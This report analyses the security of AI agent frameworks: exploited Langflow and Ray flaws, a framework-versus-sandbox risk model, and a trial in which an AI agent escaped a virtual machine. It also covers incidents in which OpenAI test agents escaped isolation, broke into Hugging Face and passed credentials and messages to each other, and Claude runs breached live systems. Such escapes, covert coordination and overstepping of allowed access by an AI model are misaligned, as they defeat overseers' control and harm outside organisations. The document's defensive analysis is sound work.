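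Advisory counts also depend on the year. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 advisories that GitHub had reviewed in 2026 by 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had the most of any project, with 629, but that was only 6% of the total, and the rise affected software of all kinds. A framework whose count tripled in 2026 may therefore have done no worse than the average project.

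### What a flaw earns and who looks for it

Rewards give a rough idea of how hard a flaw is to find and how much harm it could do. In 2024, rewards for flaws in LangChain were small. The website huntr, which pays for reports of flaws in AI software, lists rewards of $125 for two medium-severity flaws. It paid $20 for the path traversal flaw in LangChain's chain loader. According to GitLab's entry, that flaw could expose an API key or lead to remote code execution, but huntr rated its severity as low, perhaps because the attacker had to control part of a path that developers would normally set themselves.

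Two years later some rewards were much larger. Microsoft paid $10,000 for the flaw in its Agent Framework. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, an entry against OpenAI's Codex won $40,000 using a single flaw in how Codex handled special sequences in its input. Rashidi reports that the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, an average of about $27,600 each.

Prizes are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because organisers set them partly to attract contestants to a new category. A more revealing result may be that several of the contest's attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about. The vendors were evidently receiving reports or finding flaws themselves, which is a sign of maturity. But a flaw that several people find independently probably wasn't hard to find.

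Academic researchers had paid little attention to flaws in agent frameworks and sandboxes until recently. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers published from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. Only three of the 85 were about agents that execute code. About two-thirds dealt with prompt injection, jailbreaks and other manipulation of what the model reads, while four dealt mainly with flaws in how agents act, such as tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape.

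That review probably undercounts the existing research, because each paper had to fit one main category and, as the authors warn, databases may not yet have included the newest papers. Rashidi searched specifically for execution security, extended the search into 2026, and found 39 papers. That is still a small literature for software that so many companies have already installed. By comparison, a survey of kernel fuzzing alone covers 107 papers.

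### Young software, commercial interests and AI repair

Agent frameworks may become more secure as they mature, as web software did. Early web applications were full of SQL injection vulnerabilities, and modern web frameworks prevent most of them by default. Semantic Kernel's allowlists and CrewAI's shared checks are steps in that direction.

This software is new, which helps explain its flaws but is a weaker excuse for them. The developers of early web applications had to discover SQL injection and its remedy, but LangGraph's developers already knew the remedy and used it for only part of the vulnerable query. Software also has to last long enough to mature, and projects in this field change quickly. Cohere archived Terrarium soon after fixing a sandbox escape in it, and CrewAI removed its Code Interpreter. Their users moved to other products, which may have had fewer flaws so far, or may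 just have had fewer people looking for them.

Commercial bias is a more serious problem for the comparison. Check Point, Pillar, Cymulate, BeyondTrust and Adversa all sell security products or services, and a dramatic finding about AI agents brings them publicity. The bias lies in which software these companies choose to audit. If they audit agent frameworks but not older software, the frameworks will appear worse even if their code is equally good. Most of the flaws they found are not in doubt, because the affected software's vendor confirmed or fixed them.

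Two university teams, Shifat's and Ma's, had no product to sell and found the same familiar kinds of flaw as the security companies. This is only a partial check, because both teams worked from public records that include the companies' discoveries, so their findings have some of the same bias. A fair test would give the same auditors equal time on an agent framework and on an older web framework of similar size.

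AI could also shorten the period of immaturity by helping developers test and repair their code. In one project that Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of system calls that Syzkaller used to find 24 previously unknown kernel bugs.

AI agents now write security fixes too. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories whose fixes credited a coding agent, most often Claude. The true number may be higher, since developers don't have to record that they used one. The team found no clear gain in how quickly GitHub reviewed these advisories. Reviews took 22 days on average, compared with 19 for other advisories published in the same months. Review time is counted from when an advisory is published, so it doesn't show whether the agents wrote the fixes faster.

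A more ambitious approach is to prove that the code is correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

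Proofs like this could help the lower layers most. They could rule out memory errors like the one in Cloud Hypervisor's disk code, or those in the old parsers that frameworks use to read documents. Most frameworks are written in languages such as Python that already prevent most memory errors, and their flaws are usually failures to restrict what an outsider can do. A proof could cover these flaws too, but only if someone first wrote down the correct restriction. CrewAI's silent switch to a weaker sandbox was documented behaviour, so a proof that the code followed its documentation would not have ruled it out.

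Faster repair also doesn't ensure that fixes reach users. The copy of Cloud Hypervisor in arrakis had two flaws that Cloud Hypervisor's developers had already fixed, but users still needed someone to change one version number in an install script to get the fixes.

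## Attacks seen on exposed frameworks

Counts of flaws include those that researchers have found but attackers may not have used. Check Point's attack on LangGraph, for example, was a demonstration. The best evidence of real attacks concerns Langflow, a tool for building agents, and Ray, which distributes AI workloads across many machines. Both run code for their users over a network.

### Why Langflow runs code by design

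Langflow is an open-source agent framework with a web interface. Users build an agent or workflow, called a flow, by dragging components onto a canvas and connecting them, for instance a model to a document search. IBM owns Langflow through its purchase of DataStax.

Each component is Python code that the server runs when it builds the flow. Anyone who can change a component can therefore run code on the server. The product is designed to allow this, so a missing login check can be enough for an attack, as with OpenHands' control server.

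Langflow servers are also easy to reach and valuable to attackers. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, an analysis by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity from the security company VulnCheck, points out that users can share a flow as a public "playground", where outsiders can talk to the agent without installing anything. The server behind it often holds keys to AI services and databases. VulnCheck knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and had listed 12 by 11 August 2026.

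### Four flaws that attackers used

VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws separate from CISA's KEV catalogue. The dates below show when each organisation listed the flaw, which may be well after the first attack.

| Flaw | CVSS score | What the attacker needs | VulnCheck's list | KEV catalogue | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | Network access | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 1.3.0 |
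| CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | A Langflow user who visits a malicious page | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | First release after 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | Network access | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | Network access, and an account unless automatic login is on | 8 June 2026 | Not listed by August 2026 | 1.9.0 |

**CVE-2025-3248** was a flaw in the feature that checks a component's code. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), an attacker could use it to run code on the server without logging in. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login, but an attacker who got into a user's account could still run code through the feature.

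**CVE-2025-34291** let a malicious web page take over the account of a Langflow user who opened it, and then run code on the server. Browsers normally limit what a page on one site can do with a visitor's login on another. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* explains that Langflow accepted requests carrying a user's login from any site, and didn't protect the feature that renews the login against such requests. As in AutoJack, the page reached a service through the victim's browser, but here a person, not an agent, opened it. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert of 29 May, dates the fix to December 2025 and warns of active attacks.

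**CVE-2026-33017** was in the feature that builds public flows. According to its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the feature was intentionally accessible without a login. It was supposed to run the flow stored on the server, but it also accepted a replacement flow from the visitor, including the code in its components. Requiring a login, which fixed the first flaw, would have defeated the feature's purpose, so the server had to stop running code that visitors supplied.

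The fix probably came too late for many operators. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the fixed version, 1.9.0, to 14 April. That was four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline for federal agencies to mitigate the flaw or stop using Langflow. Before the release, operators could block access to the feature or turn off public flows.

**CVE-2026-5027** was a path traversal flaw in Langflow's file uploads. Langflow didn't check the name of an uploaded file, so an attacker could save it anywhere the server could write, which can lead to code execution. The attack formally requires an account, but VPNCentral's *Langflow Vulnerability Exploited to Execute Malicious Code on Exposed AI Servers* notes that this requirement does little to protect servers that use Langflow's default automatic login.

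Tenable, the security company that found the upload flaw, contacted the maintainers three times in January and February 2026 and disclosed it publicly on 27 March. Accounts of the fix differ. The Hacker News (2026) described the flaw as unpatched in June, and The Stack reported that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it, but Tenable's updated advisory lists version 1.9.0 as fixed. If CrowdSec's release date is right, the fix came about three months after Tenable's first message, and nobody outside the project seems to have noticed it for several weeks.

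An operator who installed 1.9.0 in April fixed all four flaws but was still exposed to CVE-2026-9198, which affects every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 4 August. Field Effect, a security company, describes attacks that combine a login bypass with a code-execution flaw. Weeks later, Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which also lets outsiders run Python code without logging in.

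On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that two of them score 9.8 and can be exploited without an account, and that only version 1.13.0 is safe. A third lets an attacker with an ordinary account get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands. The pattern resembles runc's, where each fix closed one route to a dangerous operation and left others open, but attackers mostly needed much less skill to exploit Langflow.

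An intruder may also still have access after an upgrade. CVE-2026-33497, another path traversal flaw, let outsiders read files on the server, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Someone who copied the key could forge a login after the upgrade, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key too.

### From advisory to attack in 20 hours

The public advisory for CVE-2026-33017 appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt to exploit the vulnerability at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig, a security company, had set up vulnerable Langflow servers as honeypots to attract and record attacks. It found no published exploit at that point, so the attackers apparently worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable feature and explained how the code got in.

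The first requests only tested whether a server was vulnerable. Almost five hours later, an attacker began copying out the server's environment variables, where operators often keep keys and passwords. Both events happened on decoys, so they show how quickly attackers could act but not that any company lost data in that time. The first attack anywhere may have come sooner than 20 hours after the advisory, because Sysdig put its decoys online only after the advisory and attackers may have reached other servers first.

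Sysdig compares this with a typical patching time of about 20 days. It also cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the data can't yet include flaws from 2024 that attackers first exploit years later. Still, the Langflow case alone shows that monthly updates can be too slow for a server on the open internet, even when a fix is ready.

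AI may shorten the delay further. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) later reported that Google had found exploit_agent, an AI system that studies software updates to work out which flaws they fix, then attacks computers that haven't installed them. Some AI-made exploits failed, and Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

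### What the intruders did and who they were

Sysdig recorded attacks on its decoys from six IP addresses in 48 hours, possibly the work of only two operators. Four addresses sent identical test requests. The other two used custom scripts and sent what they found to a shared server. The scripts searched for databases and configuration files, and one tried to install more software from a server set up in advance.

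VulnCheck followed two intruders on decoys running real copies of Langflow. One entered on 20 May through the file-upload flaw, CVE-2026-5027, and spent the next ten days installing a remote-access program and a task that would restart the intruder's software every hour. The intruder then ran a program that took about 20 seconds to collect credentials and send them to an outside server.

The other intruder wanted computing power. They entered on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw for which a fix had been available for a year, and started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May. In June they switched off the system's audit log, which would have recorded their later actions. They used a second Langflow flaw to install more software, scanned for other targets and connected from the compromised system to another machine.

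Reiter and colleagues conclude that money motivated both intruders, but don't identify either one. The miner would have cost a real victim electricity or cloud fees. The stolen credentials could have done more damage, because they would have worked on other systems even after the operator cleaned up the Langflow server.

Some attackers may have worked for a state. *MuddyWater Exposed*, published by Ctrl-Alt-Intel on 4 March 2026, first attributed Langflow attacks to MuddyWater, a hacking group linked to Iran. *Extensive MuddyWater-Like Attack Campaign Against Middle Eastern Critical Infrastructure Detailed* summarises research by the company Oasis Security. The attackers scanned more than 12,000 systems, then targeted critical infrastructure in Egypt, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and India. They guessed passwords for email accounts and exploited five recent flaws, including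 CVE-2025-34291 in Langflow. The other four flaws were in unrelated products, including an email server and the workflow tool n8n.

The summary dates the start of the campaign to February 2025, probably in error for 2026, since the Langflow flaw became public in December 2025. It describes the methods only as consistent with MuddyWater's, which other groups can copy, and doesn't specify which flaw let the attackers into which organisation. Still, it suggests that capable attackers treat Langflow as another possible entry point, alongside ordinary business software.

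### Ray and the two ShadowRay campaigns

Ray isn't an agent framework, but it has the same basic design problem as Langflow. Developers use it to split a large AI job across a cluster of machines. They submit a program, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Anyone who could reach this service could submit a program without logging in, a vulnerability listed as CVE-2023-48022 with a CVSS score of 9.8.

Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability. They say that Ray is meant to run submitted code, and that operators should keep clusters on a network where they trust everyone. The first point is true, but remote-login services are also meant to run commands, and they authenticate users first. If the network is the only barrier, one wrong firewall setting lets outsiders take control of the cluster. The dispute also affects how operators respond to the CVE, because they may look for a patched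 version when the fix is to restrict access.

Attackers have exploited Ray in at least two waves, which the security company Oligo named ShadowRay. The first ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes the second, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025.

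The later attackers submitted jobs through exposed Ray dashboards and used the captured clusters to search for more clusters to attack, building a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. They mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' expensive graphics processors. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), they also stole data and used the machines to flood other organisations' servers with traffic.

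ThreatCluster's *ShadowRay 2.0 Campaign* (2026), an automated summary of the research, identifies the attackers by an online alias, IronErn440, and reports that they used AI to write some of their malicious code.

### What decoys, scans and catalogues measure

ThreatCluster also says that the campaign affected more than 230,000 Ray servers, but other reports use that number for servers exposed to the internet. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* puts the number of publicly accessible Ray machines at just over 5,000. Neither figure is a count of victims, and the two may not measure the same thing, because a scan's total depends on how it recognises the software and whether it counts machines, addresses or clusters.

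Langflow has a similar gap between exposed and vulnerable servers. In June, SecurityWeek reported that a search on Censys, a service that scans the internet, found about 7,000 exposed Langflow servers, mostly in North America. That count includes servers with up-to-date software. In August, VulnCheck found only "hundreds" that were both active and vulnerable. VulnCheck's figure is closer to the number an attacker could break into, though it doesn't explain how it tested for vulnerability. Scans can also mistake decoys for real servers, and they miss servers on private networks.

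Honeypots provide direct evidence that an exploit works and that somebody is using it, but they are a poor measure of how many attackers there are. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports 360 attempts on decoys through CVE-2026-0768 in the first few days, all from about 20 addresses. VulnCheck's total of more than 15,000 successful attempts through three flaws could also come from a small number of persistent scanners.

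Decoys mostly attract people who scan the whole internet for any vulnerable server, because a group that wants one company's data has no reason to touch them. Decoy data therefore probably overstates cryptocurrency mining relative to espionage. The companies that run decoys, like those that audit frameworks, also have a commercial interest in dramatic findings.

First accounts of an attack can be incomplete. On 9 June VulnCheck said that attackers had used CVE-2026-5027 to write what looked like test files. It later found that an intruder had used the flaw to take control of a decoy 20 days before that statement. Different companies' decoys also record attacks at different times. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-33497 as exploited on 11 August, but CrowdSec saw its first attempt on 19 August. By the end of the month, CrowdSec had counted attempts from 275 addresses.

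In August, the KEV catalogue contained only six of the 12 Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's list. It omitted CVE-2026-5027, although the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet attacks, had also confirmed exploitation by 10 July, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026). CISA listed CVE-2025-34291 almost four months after VulnCheck did, which would have delayed any operator who waited for the catalogue.

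A KEV entry doesn't give the number of victims or the extent of the damage. The entry for CVE-2026-33017, which GCVE reproduces, lists use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown". Together, these sources show that attackers have repeatedly exploited Langflow and Ray, sometimes within a day of an advisory, but they don't support an estimate of how many organisations lost data.

### Why attacks through planted text are harder to see

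All the Langflow and Ray attacks described here went through ordinary web interfaces, and none required a model to follow planted instructions. Attackers may prefer this simpler method, since one request to an unprotected server works reliably. But researchers would also have much more trouble detecting attacks that use planted instructions.

A honeypot records incoming connections, so it misses an attacker who plants text for an agent to read and never connects to the victim's server. To catch this kind of attack, a researcher would have to run decoy agents that read a lot of material and happen to reach a page containing the planted text. Internet scans also miss agents that accept no incoming connections.

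Planting instructions in text that an agent reads may leave little trace on the victim's side. Security software can notice a strange new program when an intruder runs a shell on a Langflow server. But an agent that follows planted instructions to read a document and email it uses its own tools and credentials, and the same actions would be normal on another day. To find the cause, the operator has to recognise a few hostile sentences in a record of what the model read before it acted, and few outsiders see such records.

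Some of these attacks also don't involve a flaw with a CVE number, so the KEV catalogue can't list them. If a developer gives an agent access to private files and outgoing email, an attacker may be able to misuse both through planted text without any bug in the framework. The prompt-injection cases that Zhong and colleagues collected are known only because people noticed and published them. The shortage of confirmed attacks through planted text is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

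## Whether the agent layer is an easier way in than the systems beneath it

The Langflow attacks show that intruders will use an unprotected agent framework when they find one, but not that frameworks are easier to break into than the sandboxes, kernels and virtual machines beneath them. On either route, the attacker usually wants a foothold, a first position inside an organisation's systems from which to look for credentials and reach other machines. The routes differ in what an attacker needs to gain that foothold and in how useful it is.

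### Why the framework looks like the easier route

An attacker who goes through the sandbox must first get hostile code running inside it, perhaps through planted text that leads the model to write the code or a malicious package that the agent installs. The code must then get past the isolation engine. Even then, the attacker may land on a machine that only runs sandboxes and holds no keys to outside services.

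The route through the framework is shorter than the route through the systems beneath it. The framework often runs outside the sandbox, so an attacker who can execute code in it is already on the host. The flaw that lets the attacker in can be as simple as a missing login check. The framework also tends to hold the credentials the attacker wants next.

Operators can't restrict an agent framework as tightly as they can restrict a sandbox. A sandbox for drawing charts works without network access, but a framework that accepted no text from outsiders couldn't read email, browse the web or review a stranger's code, which are tasks people install agents to do.

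### Why the framework may be a poor target

Many of the published flaws can be exploited only in particular setups, such as a self-hosted LangGraph server where users control the history filter, or a pre-release version of AutoGen Studio.

These conditions matter less to attackers who scan the whole internet for any vulnerable server than to those who want to get into one particular company. A targeted attacker needs that company to run the affected version in a way that exposes the flaw, and usually can't tell from outside whether it does.

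Limiting the credentials a framework holds and the systems it can reach also makes it less useful to an attacker who compromises it. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the harness never receives the credentials for outside services. An attacker who took over the harness could probably still misuse those services through the proxy during the intrusion, but couldn't steal the credentials from it. If the harness could reach only the proxy, the model and the sandboxes, the attacker would have to break into another system to do much more.

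The disagreement is therefore partly about which installations people have in mind. The first argument fits a framework on a developer's server with its keys in environment variables, while the second fits one that a security team has isolated. Internet scans can count exposed servers but can't show where operators keep their keys.

### A simple model of the two routes

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show when it is better to fix the framework and when to strengthen the sandbox. Let f be the chance, over a year, that a framework flaw gives an attacker direct access to the host. Let h be the chance that hostile code runs in the sandbox, and b the chance that the sandbox's boundary then fails. The sandbox route needs both events, so its chance is hb. If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither works is (1 − f)(1 − hb), and the chance that at least one does is:

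1 − (1 − f)(1 − hb)

| Case | f | h | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 50% | 2% | 5.95% |
| Boundary twice as strong | 5% | 50% | 1% | 5.48% |
| Framework twice as safe | 2.5% | 50% | 2% | 3.48% |
| Weak boundary | 5% | 50% | 20% | 14.5% |
| Weak boundary, made twice as strong | 5% | 50% | 10% | 9.75% |
| Weak boundary, framework twice as safe | 2.5% | 50% | 20% | 12.25% |

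At the starting values, halving f removes about five times as much risk as halving b. Halving f is better whenever f is larger than hb. With these values of f and h, b would have to exceed 10% before it was better to work on the boundary.

The two routes are not independent if one cause, such as slow patching or a stolen administrator's password, can open both. This has little effect on the total chance that at least one route works, as long as each route's own chance stays the same. At the starting point, the total would be 6% if the two routes never both worked and 5% if the sandbox route worked only when the framework route did too.

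Dependence is much more harmful among layers that an attacker has to defeat in turn. Suppose the sandbox is a container that fails 10% of the time inside a virtual machine that fails 20% of the time. If the two fail independently, b is 2%. If a single flaw could defeat both, perhaps in a service they both rely on, b could be as high as 10%, which would raise the total from 5.95% to 9.75%.

The model also counts every successful attack as equally harmful, whether or not the compromised host holds credentials. An operator would therefore have to weight each route by what the attacker could reach from it.

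### How well virtual machines hold capable agents

Setting b to 2% assumes that the lower layers are hard to break. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test that casts doubt on this for ordinary virtual machines. An engineer at the security company gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber access to a virtual machine on a Linux computer and told it to break out and read a file on the host.

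Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt only crashed the host. That attempt used a publicly known flaw in the host kernel that the engineer hadn't patched. After an update, the agent escaped through flaws that the software's developers had already fixed, but the fixes hadn't reached the engineer's version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the agent escaped again, mostly through previously unreported flaws. It worked for about 12 hours at a stretch with little guidance.

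The setup helped the agent in some ways. The engineer used an old release of Linux, chosen for its stability, and had turned off the kernel's defences against processor flaws, though the agent couldn't reliably take advantage of that. This was one person's trial on one machine, so it can't provide an escape rate to replace the invented value of b.

When the engineer switched to Firecracker, the agent crashed the machine through kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is "a substantially harder target", but says the agent might have succeeded with more time. It considers slow delivery of patches a serious weakness and recommends treating any system awaiting fixes as vulnerable. It also advises operators to limit what agents can reach and how long they run, to monitor them, and to start each task in a clean environment.

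Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted the findings under the verdict "It won't work", which is broader than the evidence because Firecracker also runs virtual machines and it held. Some reported escapes don't test the virtual machine's isolation. For example, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* describes the SharedRoot attack on Claude Cowork as a breakout, but the attack relied on files that Cowork had shared with the virtual machine.

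The "weak boundary" rows of the table may therefore be more realistic for a general-purpose virtual machine on an outdated host, and in those rows strengthening the boundary helps more than fixing the framework. The claim that the framework is the easier way in is more convincing for an up-to-date Firecracker host. But capable agents can look for flaws in frameworks too, which would raise f. Trail of Bits didn't give the same agent a framework to attack, so its results can't show which layer it would have broken through first.

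### The Hugging Face incident

Frontier AI developers have a special reason to care about the boundary because they deliberately run hostile code. To measure how well a model can attack computers, they give it hacking tasks, often with its safeguards turned off. In the mathematical model above, h is close to 1 for these tests, so the boundary matters more than the framework once b exceeds f.

In July 2026, tests of this kind at OpenAI led to a real attack that the company had not intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tasks. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

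The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

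The agents reached the internet mainly through Artifactory, a conventional product for storing and distributing software packages, rather than through an agent framework or an isolation engine. OpenAI ran Artifactory so that agents could install software without contacting public sites, but it had flaws that its developer didn't know about. At one point an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got around them through Artifactory.

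Agents in separate tests also left each other messages, tools and stolen credentials through Artifactory, which many of OpenAI's research workloads accessed with the same credential. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and removed the shared credential from new workloads, but the agents found another way to exchange messages. Later that month, agents running a different model recovered key material that earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Because one agent's success raised the chances of the others, an operator who treats test runs in an environment like this as independent attempts would underestimate the risk.

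A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they shut it down, but cyber tests resumed two days later. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the main activity there. It says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

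The central security lesson in OpenAI's report is that controls must be independent and that no control is fully reliable. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment's container service and required all workloads there to run in microVMs. It is also adding separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster, so an agent that gets past one must still get past the other.

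Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' live systems, according to McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos. According to The Record, Anthropic's models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake and took what they found for part of the exercise, while OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

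McKerchar argues that these were failures of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. That fits Anthropic's cases well, since closing the connection would have prevented them. It fits OpenAI's cases only partly, because although narrower credentials and an earlier halt to the tests would have helped, no routine patch existed for flaws that the agents were the first to find.

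### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

The Hugging Face incident began inside a laboratory, but in October 2026 outsiders got into one. Cathedral, a security startup founded months earlier by four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found routes into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited third-party business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers.

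Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

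*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, a supplier's product was the easier way in, and the 12 hours probably don't include those days. But Anthropic has an interest in presenting it that way, and Cathedral, which sells security tools, has an interest in a dramatic result.

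Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at The Washington Post's invitation and agreed that the problem was serious, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a hard problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed fixes.

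Neither company has named the products, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contained an agent. The case is still relevant because agent frameworks can be in much the same position. A framework connected to a company's chat, mail and personnel records also comes from outside the company, has access to internal data, and may get less scrutiny than the company's own code.

A breach of agent software contributed indirectly to unauthorised access to a frontier model. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, according to Fortune (2026). They reportedly used the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that details from a breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and staff, helped them locate the model. Tom's Hardware traces the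 Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, whose software many agent developers use to call models from different companies.

LiteLLM was several steps removed from the group's access, which depended more on the contractor's credentials. Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The group could send requests to the model, but this access did not give them a copy of it.

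### What outsiders don't know about the labs' own agent software

The advice AI companies give customers is poor evidence of how they run agents internally. OpenAI tells developers to give a sandbox only narrow credentials, but many of its own research workloads shared a credential. Its commercial products have filters and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions, but the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident ran without them. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning, but it had focused more on internal coding agents than on research workloads.

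Industry practice is no better a guide to whether the agent layer is the easier way in. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) notes that the largest companies serving models to customers typically isolate workloads with microVMs such as Firecracker or userspace kernels such as gVisor. But OpenAI began requiring microVMs for every workload in its research container service only after the incident.

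Most of what outsiders know about that environment comes from the incident report. Before it was published, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation wasn't finished. The public record still doesn't show which frameworks the leading developers use internally, how quickly they update them, what credentials their agents hold, or whether an agent that reads outside web pages can also change research code. Both f and the value of a foothold depend on these details, so nobody outside the companies can estimate either with confidence.

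### From a foothold to sabotage or stolen weights

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. To steal them, an intruder has to find where the company stores them, obtain an account that can read them, decrypt them if necessary, and move them out without being stopped. A frontier model's weights are far larger than the 731-megabyte private file that the agents in the Hugging Face incident downloaded, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting and monitoring outgoing traffic. Those measures would barely affect an intruder who only wanted passwords.

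Cathedral's foothold was in business systems, and according to Anthropic, it led to none of this. Staff messages and meeting transcripts could still help a later attacker learn who has access to what. The agents at OpenAI got further into technical systems, gaining administrator control of a research cluster and obtaining tokens for services that manage secrets and access. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products, and its account includes no theft of weights.

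Sabotage requires an intruder to change training data, code or test results without being caught in review. The change may be only a few lines, so limits on outgoing traffic don't help. The agents came close to the necessary access in two places. At Hugging Face, they changed code in a private repository and proposed merging it, but the change never reached the live product. At OpenAI, they replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had run it.

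A laboratory may have little time to stop an intruder. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A laboratory that detects an intrusion the next morning may be too late to limit its spread, so the permissions it set beforehand matter more than its response.

The most dangerous agent framework in a laboratory may be one that never touches the model weights, because a coding agent with permission to change training code already has much of the access a saboteur needs. An attacker who took over its framework could submit changes under the agent's name that would look like its normal work. Review by someone who doesn't rely on that agent would still be an obstacle, provided the agent's credentials can't be used to approve its own changes.
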